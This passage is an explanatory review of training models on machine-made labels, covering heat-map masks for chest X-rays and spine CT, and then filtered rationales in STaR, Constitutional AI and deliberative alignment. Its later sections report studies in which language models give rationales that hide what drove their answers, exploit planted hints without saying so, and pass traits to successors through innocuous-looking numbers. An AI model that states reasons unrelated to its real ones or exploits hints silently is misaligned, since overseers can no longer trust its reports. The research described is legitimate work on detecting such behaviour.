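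A developer who chooses a classifier for its high AUROC can still get poor masks from its heat maps. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen film with the finding scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier's AUROC was 0.969, but the IoU between its heat maps and the reference outlines was only 0.163, and the hottest point fell on a device 35.7% of the time.

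The two findings on which heat maps scored higher than radiologists are less impressive than they look. Both often have vague edges, and the radiologists' low scores on them were easy to beat. Saporta and colleagues also compared hit rates, which measure how often the single most representative point falls inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM's hit rate wasn't significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding. Even for an enlarged heart, where the radiologists' outlines matched the reference best, their average IoU was only 0.720.

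Low resolution is part of the problem. Saporta and colleagues note that a Grad-CAM map is 14 by 14 cells, while the image is usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square about 143 pixels on a side. If a round nodule is 50 pixels across and the mask fills the cell that contains it, the IoU is less than 0.10 even though the map highlights the right spot. Their results fit this explanation. Overlap was higher for large findings and lower for long or irregular ones, and when an image had several patches of disease, the map often covered them with one large blob.

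Filtering by confidence would remove some of the bad masks. The classifier's confidence and the IoU of its heat map rose together for every finding, with a rank correlation of 0.690 for effusions. But the correlation across all findings was only 0.285, which means many confident predictions still had poor heat maps.

The comparison also favors heat maps as a source of masks, because its main results cover only films on which the classifier correctly reported the finding. Saporta and colleagues restricted the results this way so that the classifier's mistakes would not count against the heat maps, which makes sense when comparing explanation methods. But a developer producing masks also has to deal with false alarms and missed cases.

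A low score can mean that the classifier relied on the wrong part of the film, or that it relied on the right part and the heat map failed to show this. Saporta and colleagues point out that their test can't distinguish the two failures. The masks are equally bad either way, but a developer who wants better ones has to know whether to replace the classifier or the explanation method.

### When explanation methods disagree

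Different methods can produce different masks from the same classifier and image. Somani and Prasad compared Grad-CAM with LIME, which hides various combinations of small patches of an image and observes how the classifier's score changes. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, the IoU between the two methods' maps was often below 0.4. A developer who switched methods would therefore change much of the training data.

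Somani and Prasad treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability. Their combined map favors regions where several methods agree and the maps are sharply focused. But all the methods explain the same classifier, so they can agree on the wrong region. If the classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, accurate methods should all highlight the water.

Somani and Prasad also used SAM2, a segmentation model that outlines whatever object a user points to, in place of human outlines. For everyday objects, Grad-CAM highlighted on average only 50% to 60% of the area inside SAM2's outline. With LIME and a related method called SHAP, 30% or more of the highlighted area often fell outside SAM2's outline.

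The stand-in partly depends on the maps it is used to check. SAM2 needs points marking the object to outline, and this method takes those points from the heat maps. If the hottest points are on the water, SAM2 may outline the water accurately, and the heat map will then appear to match its object.

Another reason for caution is that the paper's coverage figure of 50% to 60% doesn't fit its comparison with human outlines. Against human outlines of the same kind of photographs, Grad-CAM had an average IoU of 0.70. IoU can't exceed the share of the object that a map covers, because it also penalizes area outside the object, so these maps must have covered at least 70% of the object on average. Either the two comparisons used different cutoffs, or SAM2's outlines differed considerably from the human ones.

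SAM2 was more successful at improving masks. When Somani and Prasad gave it points from the combined map, its outlines reached an IoU of 0.784 against human outlines, close to the 0.794 they list for a network trained on full human outlines. Combining several explanation methods added at least 5 percentage points over using the best single one. They credit much of the success to SAM2's ability to complete a partial map, and conclude that developers should use explanations as hints rather than as ground truth.

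These scores come from photographs, and Somani and Prasad leave a full test on medical images to future work. An edge detector has fewer clear edges to follow in a patch of edema than on an airplane. Another common shortcut gives each outline from an earlier version of SAM the label of whichever heat-map mask overlaps it most. According to *Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025), this can amplify errors instead of correcting them. For example, a small misplaced hot spot could give its label to an entire organ.

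### How shortcuts get into masks

Classifiers can learn to recognize a disease from features that have nothing to do with it, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier did. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used heat maps to see what such features look like. They trained classifiers on a mix of films common in COVID-19 research at the time. The 408 positive films came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the negative films came from a single American hospital. The classifiers could therefore use any consistent difference between the sources as a sign of COVID-19.

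The classifiers scored well on new films from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on films from hospitals in Spain. Some heat maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the letters that technicians place on a film to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the sources. On one positive film, the heat map was brightest in the bottom corners, and on another it highlighted only the diaphragm, the muscle beneath the lungs.

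DeGrave and colleagues then edited the films to check whether these features influenced the classifier's answers. In one pair, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 on the negative film, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 on the positive one, which divides them by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects, so the heat maps had highlighted a feature the classifier used.

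DeGrave and colleagues used the maps to expose the classifier's mistake, not to make masks. Masks made from these maps would have labelled side markers and image corners as COVID-19. Such a map becomes a worse label as it shows the mistake more accurately. How much of the mistake a segmentation network would learn from the masks depends on how consistent the mistake is across the training films.

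Some shortcuts are harder to spot because they have no particular location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested COVID-19 image collections with models that were each designed to pick up one type of shortcut. In COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, an image's sharpness and contrast predicted whether it was positive. Three collections assembled by medical professionals showed no such pattern. A classifier that relies on sharpness uses a property of the whole image, but its heat map still highlights some areas more than others, and the mask will look reasonable if those areas happen to be in the lungs.

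Limiting each mask to places where the disease can occur, with region maps like those in *CLARiTy*, would remove side markers and corners from the mask but wouldn't stop the classifier from using them. The masks would lie inside the lungs, and the developer would have deleted the clearest evidence that the classifier was relying on other parts of the image. Anyone who crops heat maps this way should therefore inspect the uncropped versions first.

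Testing at another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions in the frame differed between positive and negative films in both their datasets, so a classifier could use position as a shortcut in either. They also trained on positive and negative films from the same region of Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts, but performance again dropped sharply on films from elsewhere.

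### What *CheXseg* gained from heat maps

Despite these problems, adding heat-map masks to expert outlines raised the average IoU in *CheXseg*. The table lists the scores for each finding. Its heat-map masks were not refined with IRNet, so their average is 0.142 rather than 0.156.

| Finding | Heat-map masks | Expert outlines | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened central chest | 0.236 | 0.549 | 0.543 |
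| Cardiomegaly | 0.326 | 0.445 | 0.450 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.161 | 0.388 | 0.398 |
| Atelectasis | 0.099 | 0.307 | 0.310 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.150 | 0.214 | 0.272 |
| Edema | 0.170 | 0.225 | 0.270 |
| Support devices | 0.159 | 0.246 | 0.257 |
| Consolidation | 0.056 | 0.103 | 0.114 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.077 |
| Lung lesion | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Average | 0.142 | 0.246 | 0.270 |

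About four-fifths of the gain from adding heat maps came from pneumothorax, effusion and edema, while no approach worked for lung lesions. For pneumothorax, the heat-map masks alone did better than the expert outlines alone, probably because few of the outlined training films showed one. Saporta and colleagues also had only 11 examples of pneumothorax in their CheXpert test set, so that part of the gain may depend on a handful of films.

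Expert outlines had to make up most of the training mix for the heat maps to help. When only one image in five came from the experts, the average IoU was 0.238, slightly worse than with expert outlines alone. It matched expert outlines alone at two in five and peaked at nine in ten. The 95% intervals for the best mix (0.261 to 0.279) and for expert outlines alone (0.228 to 0.264) overlap slightly, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

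Adding more heat-map masks did not make up for their low quality. Increasing the number from 100 to 20,000 raised the average IoU only from 0.129 to 0.142 when the network started from CheXpert weights. Training on about 150 expert outlines gave 0.246. If the faults were mostly random, 200 times as many masks should have helped far more, so the small improvement suggests that the masks share the same faults.

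Gadgil and colleagues attribute the combination's benefit to the number and variety of the additional films. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the heat maps with other crude masks for the same films, such as one marking the usual position of an effusion, so the gain doesn't show that the heat maps marked the disease in individual patients.

An IoU of 0.270 is also closer to expert performance than it sounds. Gadgil and colleagues calculate that *CheXseg* closed 57.2% of the gap between the best network trained on heat maps alone and a group of radiologists, which implies that the radiologists averaged about 0.36. The network scored higher than the radiologists on atelectasis, airspace opacity and effusion, though this doesn't necessarily mean that it located them more accurately. A network trained on expert outlines can learn the drawing habits of the people who made them, which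 raises its score if the test outlines follow the same habits.

### Newer medical methods

Recent work tries to get better masks from the same kind of labels. *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (Kumar, Dhamale and Sundaresan, 2026) deals with brain scans that show several types of abnormality side by side, such as the core of a tumor and the swelling around it. Separate heat maps for the two often overlap, which would give the same pixel two labels. The method first trains a classifier to recognize any abnormality and uses its heat map as an outer limit. Within that limit, the types compete for each pixel. The method then cleans up the result and trains a segmentation network on it.

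The outer limit keeps common types of lesion from crowding out rare ones, a fault that Kumar and colleagues find in earlier methods of refining masks. It also prevents later steps from restoring a lesion that the first map leaves out.

Their method did better than the other weakly supervised methods they tested, but its outlines were still rough. For the swelling around tumors, the distance between the edges of the network's outlines and the reference outlines, ignoring the worst 5%, was 29.56 mm. No other method got below 40 mm. A surgeon or radiotherapist could not rely on an outline with an error of about 3 cm.

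Heat maps can also guide a network without being its training target. In *Autoadaptive Medical Segment Anything Model* (2025), a classification branch produces Grad-CAM maps of MRI slices, which the segmentation branch uses as a starting point. The slices also have reference masks, so training can correct a segmentation that starts in the wrong place. This is close to what Somani and Prasad recommend, but it requires the masks that weak supervision was supposed to make unnecessary.

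The strongest recent result comes from *Hide-and-Seek Attribution* (Atad, Marka and colleagues, 2025), which tests its explanations before using them. The method outlines cancer that has spread to the spine, using CT images with only a "healthy" or "malignant" label for each vertebra. A generative model produces a healthy-looking version of a malignant vertebra, and the differences between the two images become candidate lesions. Many of these are harmless signs of aging or artifacts of the editing, so the method runs the classifier on one candidate at a time, with all the others replaced by healthy-looking bone.

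Each candidate's score is (h − e)/(o − e), where o is the classifier's probability of cancer for the original image, e is its probability for the healthy version, and h is its probability when only that candidate remains. If o is 0.95, e is 0.05 and h is 0.68, the score is 0.63/0.90, or 0.70. The method keeps candidates that score at least 0.5. Unlike Grad-CAM, which infers a region's importance from the network's internal values, this method changes the image and measures the effect on the classifier's probability.

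Atad and colleagues compared the masks with a radiologist's outlines using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The average Dice score was 0.87 for lesions that add bone (an IoU of about 0.77) and 0.78 for lesions that destroy bone (an IoU of about 0.64). The best competing methods scored 0.74 and 0.55. A second radiologist's outlines scored 0.81 and 0.51 against the first radiologist's, so the method agreed with the first radiologist more closely than the second did. These scores count only lesions that appear in both sets of outlines, but the method was also better than the second radiologist at detecting the first radiologist's lesions.

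These results are much better than those for heat maps on chest X-rays, though the task is easier in some ways. The method processes one vertebra at a time, and Atad and colleagues excluded vertebrae with fractures because their lesions are hard to outline. The masks also depend on the classifier's output. If the classifier mistakes a worn joint surface for cancer, that region will pass the test. If two faint lesions raise the probability only when they appear together, the method may discard both. All 94 vertebrae in the test set contained cancer, so the study didn't measure how often the method would outline a lesion in healthy bone. In normal use, the method runs only on vertebrae that the classifier has labeled malignant, so a tumor in any other vertebra gets no mask.

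## Turning written explanations into training data

Language models can train on written rationales without conversion because they are already text, whereas a developer has to turn a heat map into a mask before a network can learn from it. The hard part is deciding which rationales to keep. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them, so software or another model filters them, and the successor model learns from the ones that pass.

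### Keeping reasoning that reaches the right answer

The simplest filter ignores the reasoning and checks the answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used it to train a language model with 6 billion parameters on its own rationales. They started with a large set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples, then repeated these steps:

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
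2. Software compares the answers with the key and keeps the rationales that ended in the right one.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the software reveals the correct answer, and the model writes a rationale leading to it. If the rationale ends in that answer, the software keeps it and deletes the hint, so the example reads as if the model had worked the answer out unaided.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept, and the new model starts the next round.

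On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, the final model answered 72.5% correctly. The same starting model reached 60.0% when it trained on the answers without rationales, and a model 30 times larger reached 73.0%.

Zelikman and colleagues show that the filter works roughly like a reward. The method approximately maximizes

J = Σᵢ E[𝟙(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)]

where yᵢ is the correct answer to question i, ŷᵢ is the model's answer, and 𝟙 is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The rationale doesn't appear in the reward, so a sound argument and a silly one earn the same if they end in the same place.

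Keeping only rationales that lead to correct answers can let through bad reasoning. This matters little in arithmetic, because one wrong step in an addition nearly always produces a wrong total. It matters more in multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess among five choices is right 20% of the time. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 500 of 1,000 such questions and guesses on the rest. About 100 guesses will be correct, so about 600 rationales will pass the filter, and one in six of those will be worthless. With yes-or-no questions, about 250 guesses will be correct, and a third of the 750 rationales that pass will be worthless. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem.

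Giving the model more attempts makes the problem worse. Ten independent random guesses at a five-choice question have an 89% chance of including the right answer. When the researchers sampled more varied attempts to enlarge the training set, they got more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models did worse.

Some of the rationales that passed are plainly bad. In one example, the question is where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home. The model writes that squirrels are not small dogs and concludes that the answer is a tree. In another, from an experiment in which the model had seen hints during training, the question is where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model writes that people wait for flights at airports, then answers "train station", which matches the answer key. Its reasoning supports "airport", which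 is arguably a better answer, but the filter checks only the final answer against the key.

Zelikman and colleagues also warn that the method will amplify a bias in the questions if the bias helps the model match the answer key. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier, which recognized hospitals instead of disease, would have passed a filter that checks only answers whenever its answers were right. Zelikman and colleagues did find some encouraging examples in which the rationales ignored a person's gender when it was irrelevant, but this is weak evidence because a rationale can leave out something that influenced the answer.

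### Criticism based on written principles

No answer key shows whether a reply to a malicious request is harmful. *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a two-stage method that relies instead on 16 written principles. One of them favors the reply of a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person".

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. The researchers instruct the model to criticize its answer based on a randomly chosen principle, then to rewrite the answer accordingly. They run this cycle of criticism and rewriting four times for each of 182,831 prompts, about three-quarters of which were written by a model. They then train a new model on the prompts and the rewritten answers, leaving out the criticisms.

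Nothing in this stage checks whether a criticism is fair. When Bai and colleagues read a sample from their largest model, they found that the criticisms "often made inaccurate or overstated" points, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals. Asking large models to rewrite an answer without criticizing it first worked almost as well, so the criticisms can't account for most of the improvement. A developer who saved the criticisms as a record of what was wrong with each answer would collect many errors.

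In the second stage, a model compares two answers to the same prompt and chooses the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices train a preference model, which learns to score any answer, and its scores serve as the reward for further training. A model made all the harmlessness comparisons, while people made the 135,296 comparisons used for helpfulness.

The comparing model picked the right answer more often when it reasoned in writing first, but its stated probabilities, which were fairly accurate without reasoning, became less accurate. The written reasoning usually committed to one answer before the model gave its choice, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Training on those labels produced models with more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by forcing every probability into the range from 40% to 60%. This keeps the direction of each judgment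 but discards most of its stated confidence, so 98% becomes 60%.

The comparing model can penalize only harms it recognizes. If it favors a harmless mannerism, training will exaggerate that mannerism. After too much training, models became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. The researchers noticed this by reading the replies, and rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction.

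They also had people compare the finished models, which gave evidence from outside the training loop. Crowdworkers judged the models trained on AI feedback less harmful than models trained on human feedback. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer a reply that explained its objections over one that dodged the question, while the older human feedback had probably rewarded dodging. As with radiologists' reports and image labels, part of the gap came from a change in the labelling rules.

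### Reasoning about a policy

In Constitutional AI, the criticisms influence the training data but are not part of it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that trains a model on the reasoning itself. OpenAI used this method for its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before answering.

The developers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. They give it a user's request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. A grader, another model with access to the policy, scores the results, and the developers keep the high-scoring ones. They delete the policy text from those examples before using them for training, so the model learns to recall the rules from memory. Finally, the same grader supplies the reward for a round of reinforcement learning. No person writes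 or labels any of the reasoning.

Deleting the policy resembles deleting the hint in STaR, because in both cases the successor learns to produce the reasoning without the text that made it easy to write. But STaR filtered its examples with an answer key from outside the model, while here a model judges whether another model has applied the policy well. If the grader misinterprets a rule, the error affects the training examples and then the reward. The grader also can't determine from the text whether the reasoning led to the answer or merely accompanied it.

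OpenAI reports that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o both at resisting attempts to get around its rules and at answering harmless requests that looked suspicious. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the method is good at teaching a model which rules to follow, but he objects to relying on it for more than that. He argues that because the model judges outputs inside its own training loop, mistakes in the starting conditions will harden and grow. People check the outputs after training, but he expects them to find only problems they can already recognize.

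Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small language models on safety reasoning from seven stronger teacher models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, filtered the examples, supplied the reward and also judged the finished models.

Larger teachers gave safer answers but didn't reliably produce safer successors. When the successors answered unsafely, they often still included the kind of reasoning they had learned. They were also inconsistent, and when given eight attempts at a request they had first answered unsafely, they often answered safely in more than half of them.

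Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the successors' unsafe answers to behavior that remained from before safety training. The successors had learned to write safety reasoning more thoroughly than they had learned to act on it. The researchers compared each successor's internal values with those of the same model before that training, and found that the two were more alike on unsafe answers than on safe ones. Picking whichever of eight answers showed the least similarity reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but scores on two tests of general ability fell by about 8% and 11%.

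A classifier that checks only whether a teacher model's responses are safe also lets through poor reasoning, which a larger model can then learn. When a successor with 14 billion parameters learned from the filtered responses of a teacher with 1.5 billion, its scores on general tests fell by 48% to 57%.

### Stated reasons that leave out the real cause

These filters can reject a bad answer, and a grader can reject an argument that reads badly, but none of them can reject one that reads well and had little to do with the answer. Researchers call a rationale unfaithful if it doesn't reflect what determined the answer, and they usually test for this by deliberately introducing a known influence on the answer.

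A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test with six types of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful rationales were longer than the faithful ones, so a reviewer can't take detail as a sign of honesty.

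Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

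The higher figures are encouraging, but the measurement is unreliable. In earlier work, Young classified the rationales in the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, two of the classifiers agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.06). A ten-point difference between two studies could therefore come from how they classified the rationales.

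A developer who trains on final answers alone will discard most mentions of the hint. By a simple keyword count, Young's models mentioned it in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but final answers are also usually much shorter, and summaries omit things for innocent reasons.

Whether a model mentions a hint can depend on whether the hint helps or harms. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles, acknowledging harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This could be a problem for methods like STaR that filter rationales by their answers, because helpful hints lead to right answers, and the filter then keeps the rationales least likely to mention the hint.

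Rewarding right answers doesn't seem to fix this. Chen and colleagues found that outcome-based reinforcement learning made models only slightly more faithful, and the improvement soon levelled off. When the training led models to exploit hints more often, the models still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Models also give unfaithful reasons without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary benchmark questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, then "yes" again when asked whether it is shorter, and gives a coherent argument each time. At least one of the arguments is wrong, and the model may have favoured "yes" for reasons it never stated. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but were still not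 entirely faithful.

An unfaithful rationale isn't necessarily a bad training example. If a model guesses the answer to an algebra problem and then writes a correct proof, a successor can learn from the proof. The danger is greatest when reviewers can't check the argument independently and rely on it to learn why the model gave its answer. Suppose a model approves a loan because of the applicant's name but writes a sensible paragraph about income. A reviewer will approve the example, and the successor will learn to make the same decisions and justify them by citing income.

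### Training models on what interpretability tools find

One response is to train models to describe the real causes of their answers. This requires an answer key, but no one has a list of those causes. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used existing interpretability methods to make an answer key.

The researchers built their most direct answer key by removing part of the input. They gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question ending with a line such as "Hint: A", then ran it again without that line. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and what it would become. Before training, its predictions matched the recorded result 8.9% of the time, and it rarely predicted any change. Training raised this to 83.4%. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training to predict Qwen's answers, reached only 58.1%, which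 suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining itself.

Researchers can also create an answer key by changing the model's internal values. While the model completes "Paris is the capital of", software replaces some of those values with ones recorded from "Rome is the capital of" and checks whether the answer changes. Training the model to predict the result raised the share of predictions that matched exactly from 5% to 64%.

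Both keys record what happened in an experiment, so they are about as trustworthy as the experiment. Removing one thing at a time can mislead. If the question contains two hints and either is enough to change the answer, removing either one alone won't change the answer, so the key will list both as irrelevant. A model trained on this key will learn to report that neither hint influenced the answer.

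The weakest answer key consists of descriptions of features, which are patterns in the model's internal values that become active on particular kinds of text. A language model wrote these descriptions from examples of that text, and Li and colleagues took them from Neuronpedia, a public database. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to produce such descriptions for its own features. On new features, its descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to Neuronpedia's.

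A person then examined 100 of the descriptions that had scored zero. Only about 27% were unexplained failures by the trained model. Vague or wrong entries in the key accounted for 43.5%, and the rest came from mistakes by the scoring model or features that were active too rarely to describe well. In one case of a wrong entry, the feature responds to phrases such as "rather than". The trained model correctly described it as phrases that draw contrasts, but scored zero because Neuronpedia describes it as technical vocabulary about computing.

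This is good evidence that a later model can improve on the labels it was trained on, but it covers only one kind of error. A false description that the model had copied from Neuronpedia would have scored well and would not have been among the 100. The trained model's descriptions also slightly outscored Neuronpedia's own on a second measure, in which a simulator reads a description and predicts where the feature will be active. That measure uses the feature's real activity, but the simulator had learned from Neuronpedia's labels, so it may share some of their biases.

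Training also changes the model, while the answer key stays the same. Li and colleagues' explainers describe the model as it was before this training. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against direct experiments whenever the stakes are high.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built a simpler key out of what they call "pseudo-faithful" explanations. Their models classified short texts. For each word w in a text x, software blanked out the word and measured the effect on the model's prediction ŷ:

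I(w | x) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to "I hate waking up early" being negative, but only 40% when "hate" is blanked out. The influence of "hate" is the difference, 0.55. The word with the greatest influence becomes the correct explanation, and the model learns to give it in one of three ways: naming the word, blanking it out, or replacing it with a word that should reverse the prediction. An explanation counts as faithful if making the corresponding edit changes the model's prediction. The table shows the share of faithful explanations before and after training for the larger of two models.

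| Form of explanation | Sentiment of posts | Logical relation between two sentences | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Blank it out | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Replace it | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Across both models, 15 of the 18 scores rose. Training on one form of explanation often improved the others, which makes it less likely that the models had only memorized a format.

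The key also did poorly on this test. In a sample of posts, its explanations changed the prediction only 30% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the form. Some of these failures may be harmless, since the most influential word can matter without being enough to reverse the answer. Others come from a flaw in the method. If a post contains both "hate" and "awful", blanking either one alone may hardly affect the prediction, and the key will contain a less important word instead. The test can't reveal this flaw, because for two of the three forms it uses the same operation that built the key. For this reason, Doi and colleagues call their explanations "pseudo-faithful" and don't claim to have found the true ones.

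### Traits that pass through filtered data

Even a perfect filter for bad reasoning would check only the text's content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a successor can pick up a trait from text that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. Software discards any output that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A successor that trains on the remaining numbers, without seeing the instruction about cats, answers "cat" more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

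Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and the successor started from the same base model, but not when they started from different ones. A reviewer could read every number in the training set and find nothing to remove, because the signal affects only models that closely resemble the teacher. Such resemblance is common, since developers often use one version of a model to produce training data for the next.

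Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It depended on LoRA, a popular shortcut that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The preference faded with too few or too many additional weights, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model that originally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers did so in 50.4% after training when the same introductory instruction ("You are Qwen...") appeared in both training and testing. When the test included no instruction, the trained model named wolves in 12.9% of its answers.

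These results make it unlikely that every model passes its preferences to every successor, but they are only partly reassuring. LoRA is a standard tool, and Pathmanathan and Huang used it in their experiments, as did Doi and colleagues. Many developers also use the same introductory instruction in training and in the finished product, and the effect was strongest under that condition. Cloud and colleagues also observed the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains customers' versions of those models.

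The experiments involve favorite animals and lists of numbers, so they don't show how often a serious flaw would pass through a set of written rationales. They do suggest precautions, such as taking rationales from a teacher with a different base model or training all of the successor's weights. Nief and colleagues also cite Schrodi and colleagues, who eliminated the effect by excluding from training the few positions in the text where the teacher's predictions differed from the successor's.

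## Which errors a later model copies and which it corrects

Some wrong labels get past every filter, but a successor doesn't necessarily copy them. VisualCheXbert, for example, matched radiologists' readings more closely than the software that produced its initial labels. A successor can be more accurate than its teacher because it learns patterns that hold across many examples, and many of the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern. Mistakes that do follow a pattern are more dangerous because the successor can learn them too.

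### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a teacher model labels thousands of chest X-rays that show similar cases of pneumonia, and gets four in five right. If the ones it mislabels look no different from the rest, the later model can't learn which mistakes to copy. It can only give all the X-rays the same answer, and the most common label is the correct one. If the mistakes are independent, the majority label among five of these X-rays is correct 94% of the time.

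On another kind of film, the teacher may label only one in five correctly. The majority among five of those labels is correct 6% of the time, so the successor learns to make the same mistake.

A label error is systematic for a successor model if the successor can predict it from the input, and random otherwise. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a teacher model's errors don't come from a random process, since each input has either a right or a wrong label. Whether an error acts as random therefore depends on what the successor can detect. If a teacher fails on blurry films, its errors are systematic for a network that can detect blur and close to random for one that can't.

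Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared a teacher's own errors with random errors at the same accuracy. They trained simple classifiers to answer science questions using a language model's internal features. The teacher had only some of the features and the successor had all of them, so the successor could reproduce any of the teacher's mistakes. When trained on the teacher's labels, the successor improved very little on the teacher. When trained on correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy, it became much more accurate than its labels. The researchers also added random flips to a teacher's labels, and the successor ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips, because training had removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

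### How a blind spot can become total

In an invented example, 800 of 10,000 images show a typical form of a disease, 200 show an atypical form and 9,000 show no disease. The teacher finds 95% of the typical cases and 20% of the atypical ones, with no false alarms. The successor recognizes each kind of image and gives every image of that kind the label the teacher gave it most often. It therefore finds all the typical cases and misses all the atypical ones, but overall accuracy hides this failure because it is 98% for both models.

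| Kind of image | Number | Teacher flags | Successor flags | Successor's output if it gives probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical disease | 800 | 760 | 800 | 0.95 |
| Atypical disease | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Healthy | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models detect 800 of the 1,000 cases, a sensitivity of 80%, but the teacher detects a few atypical cases and the successor misses them all. Comparing the successor's outputs with the teacher's labels would raise little suspicion, because they agree on 99.2% of images.

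The teacher's overall sensitivity doesn't determine how many cases its successor finds. A teacher that found 80% of each type would also have found 800 of the 1,000 cases, but its successor would have found all of them.

The example assumes the successor can sort the images perfectly. It would do better if it couldn't distinguish atypical disease from typical disease, because it would then treat them as one group of 1,000 images with 80% positive labels and find every case. If it couldn't distinguish atypical disease from healthy tissue, it would miss the atypical cases, because more than 9,000 negative labels would outnumber the 40 positive ones.

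The example also assumes that the teacher's mistakes are random within each kind of image, but the 40 atypical cases the teacher found would probably have something in common, such as larger lesions. A successor could learn to find those too, in which case it would miss about as many atypical cases as the teacher did, instead of all of them. Real training also doesn't always reproduce the majority label, especially when a group has few examples.

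A successor that outputs probabilities can retain the information about atypical cases. An ideal successor would give them a probability of 0.20, the share of them that the teacher labelled positive. It would still miss them all with the usual cutoff of 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.10 would find all 1,000 cases without a false alarm. The developer would need some correct labels to see this, because measured against the teacher's labels, the lower cutoff seems to add 40 correct detections and 160 false alarms.

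Probabilities help less if the teacher also makes mistakes on healthy images. If it flags 25% of healthy lungs with old scars, the successor will rank those lungs above atypical disease, so any cutoff low enough to catch the disease will also flag the scarred lungs. More generally, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on how well a successor's probabilities match reality, and finds that the quality of the teacher's own probabilities is one of the main limits.

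### Training on one's own labels

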